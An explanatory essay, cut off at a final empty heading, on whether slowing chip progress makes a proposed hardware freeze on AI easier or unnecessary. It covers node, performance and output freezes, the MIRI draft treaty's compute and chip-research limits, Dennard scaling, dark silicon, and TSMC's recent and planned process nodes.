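# Does the slowing of Moore's law make a deliberate freeze on chip progress easier or unnecessary?

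## What is a hardware freeze, and why does the pace of chip progress matter to it?

A hardware freeze is a proposed rule by which governments would deliberately stop computer chips from improving, or stop factories from making more of them, so that dangerous artificial intelligence stays expensive to build. Training a leading AI system, which means adjusting its internal numbers on data until it performs well, takes an enormous amount of computation on specialised chips. For some sixty years chips have become faster and cheaper along the trend known as Moore's law, but that trend has now slowed for physical and economic reasons. Whether the slowdown makes a freeze easier or unnecessary depends on what exactly has slowed and on which kind of freeze is proposed.

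### Transistors, nodes and FLOP

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon with many transistors wired into circuits. The American company Nvidia says that Rubin, an AI processor it announced in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon joined in one package.

Nvidia designs its chips, but factories called fabs make them. Fabs advance in generations called process nodes, and the newest node in volume production is the leading edge. Node names such as "3 nm" no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. A 2021 industry roadmap gave projected spacings for a 3 nm chip of 48 nanometres between the gates of neighbouring transistors (a gate switches the current) and 24 nanometres between the finest wires. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, Brian Cline, an engineer at the chip designer Arm, explains that multiplying those two distances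 gives a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. A treaty banning "nodes newer than 3 nm" would need to specify such distances to set a physical limit.

Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number of these it does per second, which depends on how precise the numbers are. In a low-precision format meant for AI, Nvidia's Rubin chip reaches 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion operations a second, against 10 for its predecessor Blackwell, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware, adjusted for inflation. It matters more to a freeze than the transistor count because it determines who can afford to build what.

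### Moore's law as Moore put it

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965), then director of research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, argued that there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Adding components at first lowers the cost of each, because more of them share the price of the silicon and the package. Past some point, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore extrapolated that trend to 65,000 components by 1975.

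Moore's law is as much an economic claim as a physical one, because Moore was predicting the chip that would be profitable to make, not the largest chip anyone could make.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, analyzed the sources of this growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. He attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines, or about 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", largely ways of wasting less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps between components. Moore thought that source was nearly exhausted, with at most another factor of four to come. He therefore expected growth to slow by the end of the decade, with the doubling time rising from one year to about two, the rate now known as Moore's law.

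Moore's law, in its settled form, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, historically with a falling cost per transistor. The engineer Carver Mead gave the law its name, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction. Chipmakers then treated it as a target, which made it partly self-fulfilling. Intel's *Press Kit* on the law makes a slightly weaker claim about price, describing a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The difference matters because the law could continue to hold for transistor counts after the cost per transistor stops falling.

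### Why anyone would freeze hardware

The reasoning fits on one line:

*cost of building a capability = computation it needs ÷ computation a dollar buys*

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of why the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls. An investment of *i* dollars buys a budget of *b* operations, so *b* = H(*i*), where H stands for the price-performance of hardware. That budget yields a system with performance *p* = A(*b*), where A stands for the efficiency of the algorithms. Hence *p* = A(H(*i*)), and as H and A improve, the investment needed to reach a fixed *p* falls.

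The cost of training an AI system to a given level of performance can fall steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues use an estimate that chip price-performance doubled about every two years over that period. At that rate, better chips explain a factor of about four in the roughly 200-fold drop. Better algorithms presumably explain most of the rest.

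Researchers distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given capability, and the performance effect is that every actor gets more capability for the same money. A dangerous ability therefore tends to appear first at whichever company spends most, and to reach smaller and perhaps less careful ones later. A hardware freeze would slow that spread, but it would restrain the leaders less, because they can buy more chips instead of better ones. The computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months in the decade after 2010, far faster than the computation a dollar could buy, so most of the growth must have come from larger budgets and longer runs.

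Chips also attract would-be regulators because they are hard to hide. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, notes that the supply chain depends on a few firms, including Taiwan's TSMC, which fabricates most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Large data centres also use enough power to be noticed. Research on algorithms is much harder to detect, and Carlsmith calculates that at recent rates of algorithmic progress, a rogue actor with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years. Any freeze on hardware alone faces this objection, because the computation needed for a given capability would keep falling even if chips stopped improving.

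### Three kinds of freeze

The pseudonymous writer gwern explored the idea of deliberately slowing chip progress in a 2012 essay, before the current AI boom. A "freeze" can mean at least three different rules, which stop different things.

A node freeze bans process nodes newer than a stated one, so it stops only the further shrinking of transistors. Designers could still rearrange the same transistors to suit AI better, switch to lower-precision number formats, join more pieces of silicon in one package, add faster memory and link more chips together. Fabs could also make chips on the permitted node more cheaply as they paid off their equipment and threw away fewer defective chips. Price-performance would keep rising, at a rate that depends on how much of the past gain came from new nodes.

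Under a chip-performance freeze, governments ban AI chips better than a stated level, whatever the source of the improvement. That closes most of those routes, but the rule has to define "better". If the limit is in FLOP/s, chipmakers can still improve memory or energy use, and if it applies to one number format, they can optimise another. Prices can also fall, and halving the price of a chip of fixed speed doubles its price-performance. Buyers can still buy as many chips as they can afford. The freeze doesn't cover phones and other products outside AI, so chipmakers could keep developing new nodes for those products and use them for AI chips once the freeze ends.

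A chip-output freeze halts or caps the number of AI chips that fabs make. It directly affects the world's total stock of computation, and scarcity would push prices up. Under a cap, though, the chips made each year could still be better than the previous year's. A complete halt would be harsher, because the stock would shrink as chips failed and nobody replaced them.

None of the three rules touches algorithms.

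### The MIRI agreement

One detailed proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

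The agreement's central limits are on training. Member states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. It would also be illegal to use more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. The 10^24 ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and about thirty models had passed 10^25 FLOP by that year, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement.

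The proposed agreement regulates chips because inspectors can count them. Within 120 days, owners would have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in a declared and monitored facility. Under Article VI, monitors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and any plant where they could not do so would have to stop production. The coalition's governing council could also impose an optional freeze on chip output, capping yearly production at a level that lets owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly. Scher and colleagues considered banning all AI chip production but decided against it because the chips could do good in permitted uses.

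The agreement restricts hardware research as well as the production and use of chips, though the main text barely mentions this. Article VIII, in the appendix with the full treaty language, lists two kinds of hardware work as restricted: "Advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and "Design of more performant or more efficient AI chips". A division of the coalition's technical body would class each restricted activity as either Controlled, and allowed to continue under monitoring and review, or Banned. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write more bluntly of a ban on research into better AI chips, but under the article the division would decide whether to ban it.

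No article bars fabs from moving past a particular node. The 28 nm node appears only in a definition that governs which chips and equipment members may sell to outsiders. No article sets a maximum speed for new chips either, although the technical body could limit how fast installed chips run. If the division banned both kinds of research, the result would be close to a node freeze and a chip-performance freeze combined, achieved by restricting research rather than production. Designs already finished would be a difficult case, because the research behind them would already be done.

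The stated reason for these restrictions is that chip progress could make violations harder to detect. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide. New ways of making chips could let someone produce them outside the handful of plants that inspectors would watch.

Price matters too. By the agreement's own figures, sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Finishing the larger run in about ten weeks would take ten times as many chips, at a cost of about $5 million. The legal limit is set in terms of computing speed, so a chip twice as fast counts double, and better chips would not loosen the limit. But each doubling of price-performance would halve a cheat's cost, first to about $2.5 million and then to about $1.25 million.

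Enforcing the research clauses would be a large job. Scher and colleagues estimate that the relevant hardware companies employ about a million people, though only a few thousand of their researchers may be crucial. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. They suggest that monitoring semiconductor companies would cost less than monitoring individuals.

Other drafts restrict hardware less. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would also ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and would lower the limit as algorithms improve. States would report large concentrations of advanced hardware but would be free to make and improve chips. A cap on training therefore does not logically require a hardware freeze; the freeze is meant to keep the cap enforceable for longer. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text to the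 MIRI agreement published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same two restrictions on hardware research but no yearly cap on output.

### Two claims about the slowdown, and a rival

If Moore's law is fading, a freeze might seem unnecessary. Once the computation a dollar buys hardly grows from year to year, physical and economic limits already hold back chip progress as the treaty was meant to, without the need for inspections.

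A more modest claim is that the slowdown makes a freeze easier. When each advance needs a more expensive fab, fewer companies can stay at the leading edge, so inspectors have fewer sites to watch and governments give up less by stopping. The two claims are in tension, because when less progress remains, a freeze requires less sacrifice but also achieves less. For a freeze to be both useful and acceptable to governments, chips must still be improving fast enough to matter but slowly enough for states to forgo the gains.

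The rival view is that price-performance can keep climbing after transistors stop shrinking, because the gains will come from elsewhere. In Moore's accounts for 1975, cleverness had already contributed more than either larger chips or finer lines. For AI chips, Pilz and colleagues credit specialisation, such as hardware support for less precise numbers, with up to a further tenfold gain in price-performance. Rubin's fivefold lead over Blackwell, a chip Nvidia announced in 2024, is also much more than one doubling of transistors would supply, even if part of it comes from a single number format. If this view is right, a node freeze would ban only the kind of progress that was already fading, and negotiators would need a chip-performance freeze, which is much harder to define.

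## What ended when Dennard scaling ended, and what carried on?

Chips have continued to improve after one source of progress ended. In the mid-2000s chipmakers lost Dennard scaling, the rule that shrinking a transistor and its voltage together keeps power per unit of chip area constant. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, levelled off after rising for decades. Transistors kept shrinking, although some observers took the levelling off for the end of Moore's law. Chips for neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, became far faster.

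### Dennard's rules

Robert Dennard of IBM and five co-authors published the rules in 1974, in a paper on transistors about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints. Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a transistor by the same number, k, and divide its voltage by k too. The electric field inside it, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same, so the transistor keeps working in the same way. The rest follows in five steps:

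1. Capacitance, the charge a transistor's gate holds per volt, depends on the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulation beneath it. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
2. Current depends on the transistor's width divided by its length, which doesn't change. Thinner insulation multiplies the current by k, but current also varies with the square of the voltage, which divides it by k². Overall it falls by k.
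3. Delay is the charge that has to move (capacitance times voltage) divided by the current. Charge falls by k² and current by k, so delay falls by k and the clock can run k times faster.
4. Power per transistor is voltage times current, so it falls by k².
5. The number of transistors in a given area rises by k², which exactly cancels the fall in power per transistor.

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as a typical value of k from one process node to the next. At that value, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each switches 1.4 times as fast on half the power. The chip can therefore do 2.8 times as much switching per second without running hotter.

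The council's formula shows what happens when the voltage stops falling:

*power per area = transistors per area × capacitance per transistor × clock speed × voltage²*

| Change per generation (k = 1.4) | Dennard's rules | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | same |
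| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | same | same |
| **Power per area** | **same** | **× 2** | **× 1.4** |

If voltage stayed fixed while clock speed kept rising, power per unit area would grow 32-fold in five generations. With clock speed fixed too, it would still grow more than fivefold.

Chipmakers had departed from Dennard's scaling rules before. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, they kept the supply voltage at 5 volts so that chips would work with the rest of the system, and power density kept rising even after they began lowering the voltage again. Early chips presumably ran cool enough to allow this, but by the mid-2000s there was little room for power density to rise further.

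### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, but some current leaks through even below it. The gate controls the height of an energy barrier, and a few electrons always have enough heat energy to cross. The number that cross rises exponentially as the barrier drops. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by about 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. That figure depends on temperature, not size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't improve it. It is also a best case, and even newer designs such as gate-all-around transistors, whose gate surrounds the channel, can only approach it.

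Leakage can be negligible for many generations and then become prohibitive within two. Consider an illustrative chip with a threshold of 0.42 volts that loses 0.1% of its power to leakage. Dennard's rules with k = 1.4 would lower the threshold to 0.30 volts. Leakage current rises tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold drops, so each transistor would leak 100 times as much. A chip of the same area would also hold twice as many transistors, at a supply voltage 1.4 times lower, so its leakage power would rise about 140-fold, to 14% of the original chip's total power. Another generation would lower the threshold to 0.21 volts and multiply leakage power by nearly 40, to over five times the original chip's total power.

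Designers could instead keep the threshold and lower only the supply voltage, but this makes the chip slow because a transistor's current depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Hardavellas (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon*, reported that transistor counts had grown tenfold in a decade while supply voltage had fallen by only 30%. Under Dennard's rules, voltage would have fallen by 68% if all of that growth had come from shrinking.

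### Flat clocks, more cores

In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), the economist Kenneth Flamm dates the stall in clock speeds to 2003 or 2004. Until shortly before he wrote, Intel had shipped no processor faster than 4 gigahertz, or four billion steps a second. IBM reached 5.5 gigahertz in 2012 with advanced cooling, but its next processors were slower. In slides for a 2017 course, a lecturer at the University of Washington recalled that in 2001 everyone seemed to expect clock speeds of 10 to 20 gigahertz.

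Performance growth slowed too, but didn't stop. Flamm found that Intel's desktop processors improved by about 60% a year from 1995 to 2000 on standard tests that run one program at a time, then by about 33% a year until 2004. From 2005 to 2016, the rate was 17% for general programs and 25% for heavily mathematical ones.

Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. This can get more work from the same power. Voltage has to rise roughly in proportion to clock speed, and power is proportional to clock speed times voltage squared, so power rises with about the cube of clock speed. A core running at 80% of full speed uses about half the power, so two such cores use about as much power as one core at full speed and can do 1.6 times the work.

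Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided between them. Under Amdahl's law, the part that must run in sequence limits the gain. If that part is a twentieth of the work, no number of cores can make the program more than twenty times faster.

Meanwhile transistors continued to shrink. According to Intel figures that Flamm reproduces, the average transistor at the 14 nm node of 2014 had about one-fifteenth the area of one at the 90 nm node of 2004, and cost about one-sixth as much. Flamm finds the reported shrinkage suspiciously uniform from node to node, more like a trend line than a set of measurements, but there is no doubt that transistors got smaller.

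Moore's law was never about clock speed. A reader of Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, made this point after a 2015 article there declared that the law had ended around 2005, largely because clock speed and performance had gone flat. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) makes a subtler version of the claim, arguing that without Dennard scaling, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. That is true if every transistor switches as often as before, but chipmakers avoided the problem for at least a decade by holding clock speeds down and leaving parts of the chip idle.

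### The dark silicon forecast

If each generation doubled the number of transistors but the power budget stayed fixed, a growing share of the chip might have to stay off. Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, a computer scientist who studied the problem, called this share "dark silicon" and explained it to an audience concerned with AI in a MIRI interview, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013).

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, tried to predict how large it would become over five generations, from 45 nm to 8 nm. They combined three models:

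- The first projected the speed and power of future transistors, using either the industry's 2010 roadmap or a more cautious forecast.
- The second used data from real processors to find the least power and area a core needs to reach a given speed.
- The third estimated how fast chips made of such cores would run twelve test programs, all chosen because they could use many cores.

To find the best design for each generation, they added cores until the chip used up 125 watts or 111 square millimetres (the power and area allotted to the cores in a four-core Intel chip of the time), or until doubling the number of cores improved performance by less than 10%.

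On the roadmap's assumptions, 21% of the chip would have to be powered off at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. The average program would run 7.9 times faster by 2024, compared with 32 times faster if performance had doubled every generation. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues considered the cautious forecast, a speedup of only 3.7 times, more realistic. The roadmap's figures still included a near quadrupling of clock speeds, which would have taken one 3 gigahertz laptop processor to almost 12 gigahertz.

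A lack of parallel work, as well as limited power, left much of the silicon dark. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised the power budget to 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs still ran no more than ten times faster, because they couldn't keep more cores busy. For ray tracing, a graphics method that follows many rays of light independently, the best 8 nm design had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark.

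### How the forecast fared

The pessimism was largely justified for ordinary processors. John Hennessy, a computer scientist at Stanford University, says in slides from January 2026 that their performance has flatlined since about 2012. Flamm notes that when PC users run every core hard, the chip slows its clock or idles some cores to stay within its heat limit.

However, designers mostly avoided leaving half the chip switched off. In November 2011, Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) argued in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* that this was unnecessary. The alternative is to run more of the chip more slowly. Hennessy (2020) describes a 24-core Intel processor that uses 165 watts with its cores at 2.2 gigahertz. Running them all at 3.4 gigahertz would use 255 watts. Within the 165-watt limit, the chip could run about fifteen cores at 3.4 gigahertz with the other nine off,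 or all 24 at 2.2 gigahertz. For work that divides well, the two options give about the same total output even if the voltage stays fixed, and running all 24 does better if the slower clock allows a lower voltage.

Spare transistors also went into accelerators, circuits built for one type of task. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) describes them as a perfect fit for a power-limited chip, because they save energy when they run and sit idle most of the time. The savings can be large. According to Hennessy's 2026 slides, a conventional processor uses 20 to 40 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to control each instruction, while multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about one. A chip that performs thousands of multiplications per instruction uses a much larger share of its power for arithmetic.

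Neural networks suit such chips because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and the chip can calculate many entries at the same time. Google's TPU v2, an AI chip from 2017, had a peak speed of 46 trillion operations a second. The TPU v7 reaches 2,300 trillion in the same number format, a fiftyfold gain. The 2011 study had projected an average gain of only 2.7-fold on its general-purpose test programs for designs resembling graphics processors (GPUs), the family that includes Nvidia's AI chips. Its model wasn't necessarily wrong about those programs, but AI turned out to be much more like ray tracing.

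Chips also stopped keeping to a fixed power budget. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that real GPUs were already using more power with each generation, and Google introduced water cooling with its TPU v3 in 2018. Hennessy's slides show GPU speed rising faster than speed per watt. Some of the gain in speed therefore came from spending more on electricity and cooling.

### How far the precedent reaches

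A freeze on new chip nodes in 2004 would have mattered a great deal for AI. It could have seemed unnecessary at the time, because clock speeds, the best-known measure of progress, had just stalled. But by Intel's figures, a ban on nodes newer than 90 nm would have blocked a fifteenfold increase in density over the next ten years, and parallel chips depended on that increase.

After 2005, transistors no longer got much faster, but designers could make up for this by using more of them, because each new node supplied more. Now density itself is growing slowly. According to the forum post *The pace of progress 4 years later*, TSMC's 3 nm node of 2023 and its later revision raised the density of the densest chips by only about 35%, where a full generation used to double it. There may also be less left to gain from specialisation, whose "easy gains" Hennessy describes as "largely harvested". The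 recovery after 2005 therefore doesn't prove that another will follow.

Forecasts from that period were also too optimistic in some cases and too pessimistic in others. Engineers in 2001 expected clock speeds that chips never reached, while the dark silicon study, which was based on general-purpose programs, gave little indication of how much AI chips would improve. Someone who calls a freeze unnecessary because transistors are improving slowly risks underestimating chip progress in the same way.

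## What do gate-all-around transistors and backside power still add?

New process nodes now save much more energy than space. TSMC's N2 process fits only about 15% more onto a chip than N3E, which went into production two years earlier, but the same circuits at the same speed use 25 to 30% less power. Much of what the leading edge still offers comes from gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC adopted with N2, and backside power delivery, which puts a chip's power wires on the back of the wafer. By TSMC's figures, a chip of fixed size and power gains roughly 10% a year from new nodes, compared with the 41% a year needed to double every two years.

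### How the gate came to surround the channel

A transistor carries current through a strip of silicon called the channel, which runs between two terminals, the source and the drain. In the flat, or planar, transistors that chipmakers relied on until the early 2010s, the gate lay on top of the channel and had poor control over the deeper silicon. As chipmakers moved the source and drain closer together, the drain's electric field began to lower the energy barrier in that deeper region, and current leaked through even when the gate was off.

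Chipmakers responded by making the channel thin and covering more of its sides. In a fin transistor, the channel stands up from the wafer as a narrow wall, and the gate covers its top and both faces. The gate controls all of the fin except its base, where it joins the wafer. TSMC delivered its first fully functional customer chip with fin transistors in 2014, at 16 nm.

In a gate-all-around transistor, a stack of thin horizontal sheets replaces the fin. The gate fills the gaps between the sheets, so it surrounds each one completely and leaves no such weak spot. Samsung began making chips with this design in 2022, and N2 is TSMC's first process to use it, as TechSpot notes.

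Better control of leakage lets designers shorten the channel or lower the voltage, but each tenfold cut in leakage takes at least about 60 millivolts, whatever the gate's shape. Suppose a fin transistor needs 70 millivolts and a gate-all-around transistor needs 65. Cutting the current 10,000-fold then takes 280 millivolts in the fin transistor and 260 in the gate-all-around one, so the designer can lower both the threshold and the supply by 20 millivolts without extra leakage. On a 0.7-volt supply, that saves nearly 6% of the switching power. A gate at the 60-millivolt limit would save about as much again, and further changes to its shape could not help.

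Sheets also give designers finer control over how much current each transistor carries. A wider channel carries more current, but designers can only widen a fin transistor by adding whole fins. They can make a sheet wide where a circuit limits the chip's clock speed and narrow where saving power matters more. TSMC calls its version of this NanoFlex. Its next full node, A14, will add fast "boost" cells and low-power cells that designers can mix on one chip, according to 快科技's *台积电1.4nm制程取得重大进展！客户可以开始设计芯片了* (2026).

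### Moving the power wires to the back

On a conventional chip, power and signals share the wiring on the front of the wafer. Current enters through thick wires at the top and descends through many layers of finer ones, losing voltage on the way. Each shrink makes this loss worse, because the loss equals the current times the resistance, and halving both the width and the thickness of a wire quadruples its resistance.

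This affects AI chips more than most because they draw so much current. A chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.7 volts draws about 1,400 amps. To lose no more than 5% of the voltage, the whole path from package to transistor must have a resistance below about 25 millionths of an ohm. Designers can raise the supply voltage to compensate, but 5% more voltage increases power use by about 10%.

Backside power delivery runs power through short, thick wires on the back of the wafer, leaving the front free for signals. AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* distinguishes three versions. The Belgian research institute Imec proposed the oldest, in which tiny vertical connections link the power network on the back to a rail that supplies each group of transistors. Intel's version is called PowerVia. TSMC's version, the Super Power Rail, will arrive with its A16 process and connects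 the back of the wafer directly to each transistor's source and drain.

EEDesignIt's *TSMC Unveils 1.6nm Process Technology* describes the direct connection as more complex than PowerVia and says TSMC left it out of its cheaper 2 nm processes because of the expense. All versions need extra steps after the transistors and signal wires are built. The fab bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer for support and removes nearly all of the original silicon. It then builds the power wiring on the exposed back, aligned with transistors only nanometres wide.

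Removing that silicon also makes the chip harder to cool. Silicon conducts heat well, and a thick layer of it spreads heat away from the busiest circuits. With backside power, the transistors sit between two stacks of wiring, and the insulation in those stacks conducts heat poorly. Hot spots can therefore get hotter even if the chip's total power falls. Stacked chips have a similar problem, which TSMC calls critical in its 2025 annual report. TSMC researchers have tested aluminium nitride films, less than half a micrometre thick, that conduct heat up to about 100 times as well as ordinary glass insulation.

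Backside power would also complicate a node freeze defined by the spacing of gates and wires, because inspectors who measured only those spacings would count TSMC's A16, which has backside power, as the same node as N2. A16 keeps the 2 nm design rules, and TSMC attributes its gains to the new power network "under the same design dimensions". TSMC puts N2P, an improved N2, 5% ahead of N2 in speed, and A16 another 8 to 10% ahead of N2P. That makes A16 13 to 16% faster than N2, about what A14 should gain over N2 by shrinking.

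### What each node adds, and what is shipping

Most figures in the table come from TSMC. SemiWiki reports the N2 figures, and Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reports the comparison of A14 with N2P. The speed and power columns show alternatives, so a designer can take one gain in full or part of each.

| Process | Compared with | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Density | Volume production |
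|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm (N7) | 16 nm | up to +30% | −55% | × 3 (logic only) | 2018 |
| N2 | N3E | +10 to 15% | −25 to 30% | × 1.15 | late 2025 |
| N2P | N3E | +18% | −36% | × 1.15 | planned for 2026 |
| A16 | N2P | +8 to 10% | −15 to 20% | × 1.07 to 1.10 | planned for 2027 |
| A14 | N2 | +10 to 15% | −25 to 30% | × 1.2 | planned for 2028 |
| A14 | N2P | up to +14% | up to −23% | not given | planned for 2028 |

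Except in the first row, density refers to a mixed chip. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives TSMC's mix as 50% logic (the circuits that calculate), 30% SRAM (the fast memory built into a processor), and 20% analog circuits.

The two A14 rows are slightly inconsistent. If A14 is 14% faster than N2P, and N2P is 5% faster than N2, then A14 should be about 20% faster than N2, yet TSMC promises at most 15%. The higher figure relies on the new boost cells, so the comparisons probably use different test circuits. Multiplying such figures across several nodes gives only a rough estimate.

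N2 is shipping in quantity. Its share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026) to 8% in the third (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). The 3 nm family earned 33% and the 5 nm family 28%. TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a node that has reached its planned size, but it is building more 3 nm fabs because demand is so strong. A ban on everything newer than 3 nm would therefore leave most of TSMC's current advanced production untouched.

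The status of A16 is less clear. In April 2026 Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said the process would be ready that year but that volume production would probably begin in 2027, depending on customers. A Taiwanese newspaper later put the start in the last quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026). TSMC plans trial production of A14 for the second half of 2027. In November 2026 it announced that version 0.9 of the A14 design kit was ready, which lets customers start designing chips.

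TSMC's rivals have also reached this stage. Intel's 18A process combines gate-all-around transistors with backside power, and laptops with 18A processors went on sale in January 2026, ahead of TSMC's A16. Intel advertises up to 15% better performance per watt and 30% higher density than its previous process, Intel 3. Samsung announced its first 2 nm phone processor in December 2025. But both companies had trouble making enough working chips, which left TSMC as the only outside supplier at this level at the start of 2026, according to Liang's *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA*.

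### The gains as annual rates

N3E entered volume production in the last quarter of 2023, according to TSMC, two years before N2. A 15% gain in density over two years is about 7% a year. At that rate, density takes ten years to double.

Energy efficiency has improved faster. A 25 to 30% cut in power at the same speed means 33 to 43% more work per joule, or 15 to 20% more each year. Dennard's rules would have given 2.8 times as much work per joule in a single generation.

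An AI chip is limited in both size and power, so density and efficiency both matter. At the same size and clock speed as an N3E chip, an N2 chip would have 15% more circuits, each using 70 to 75% as much power, so it would use 81 to 86% of the N3E chip's power in total. The designer could use the remaining power to run the clock faster, but only by 5 to 7%, because power rises with roughly the cube of clock speed. The N2 chip would then do 21 to 24% more work than the N3E chip from the same area and power.

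The same calculation for other steps gives these annual rates:

| Step | Density | Work per joule | Work from the same area and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm to 7 nm, 2014–2018 | 32% (logic only) | 22% | 28% |
| N3E to N2, 2023–2025 | 7% | 15–20% | 10–11% |
| N3E to A16, 2023–2027 (planned) | 5–7% | 16–23% | 9–12% |
| N2 to A14, 2025–2028 (planned) | 6–7% | 10–14% | 8–9% |

The rates in the first row are measured from TSMC's first working 16 nm customer chip. Volume production came later, so the true rates were probably somewhat higher. The row's density figure covers only logic, which makes it look better than a mixed chip's would. Even so, density growth has clearly slowed a lot, while growth in work per joule has slowed much less.

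If new nodes raised the productivity of a chip of fixed size and power by 10% a year, it would be 2.6 times as productive after a decade, compared with 32 times if productivity doubled every two years. The 2.6 figure doesn't account for the higher cost of wafers on newer nodes.

One forum writer argued in 2021 that transistor scaling was surprisingly robust and that supposed physical limits left far more room than people thought. Grading those predictions four years later, the writer found a stark lack of progress in density and concluded that the evidence favoured those who thought Moore's law was in trouble. No chips made on N2 were on sale yet, but a 15% gain in density would hardly have changed the grade. The writer had also predicted that AI performance would rise with transistor scaling, but found this impossible to judge because AI chips had improved so fast for other reasons that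 any contribution from density could not be distinguished.

### The memory that barely shrinks

The writer's main regret was underestimating how hard it is to shrink SRAM. TSMC's 2 nm process and Intel's 18A both reach about 38 million bits per square millimetre, a gain of just under 20% after a long period of little or no improvement.

An SRAM cell normally uses six transistors to store one bit, and designers have packed those six as tightly as they can. Part of the recent progress in logic came from using fewer fins per transistor. The densest SRAM cells already had only one fin per transistor, so designers could not remove any more.

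If SRAM stops shrinking, it limits how much the whole chip can shrink. Logic takes up half the area of TSMC's mixed chip. If that logic became 1.2 times denser with each node while everything else stayed the same size, the chip would be only 1.09 times denser after one node. After five nodes, the logic would be 2.5 times denser but the chip only 1.4 times, and SRAM's share of the area would have grown from 30% to 43%. However dense the logic became, the chip would still need at least half its original area.

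This matters for AI because the arithmetic circuits need a constant supply of numbers. The chip can quickly reuse numbers held in SRAM, but fetching them from separate memory chips takes much more time and energy. A designer who uses a new node to add arithmetic circuits must therefore also find room for more SRAM or accept more slow fetches. Stacking SRAM on a separate piece of silicon can help, but that is a gain from packaging, which a node freeze would still allow.

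SRAM is still shrinking, but slowly. A16 should raise its density by up to 8 to 10%, according to Wccftech. TSMC reports an A14 cell smaller than 0.017 square micrometres, according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* estimates that this could be a reduction of more than 19%, which implies an earlier cell of about 0.021 square micrometres. TSMC's 5 nm process already had a cell of that size in 2020. If A14 arrives in 2028 as planned, the number of cells per unit area will have grown by about a quarter in eight years, or less than 3% a year.

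### What the roadmaps promise next

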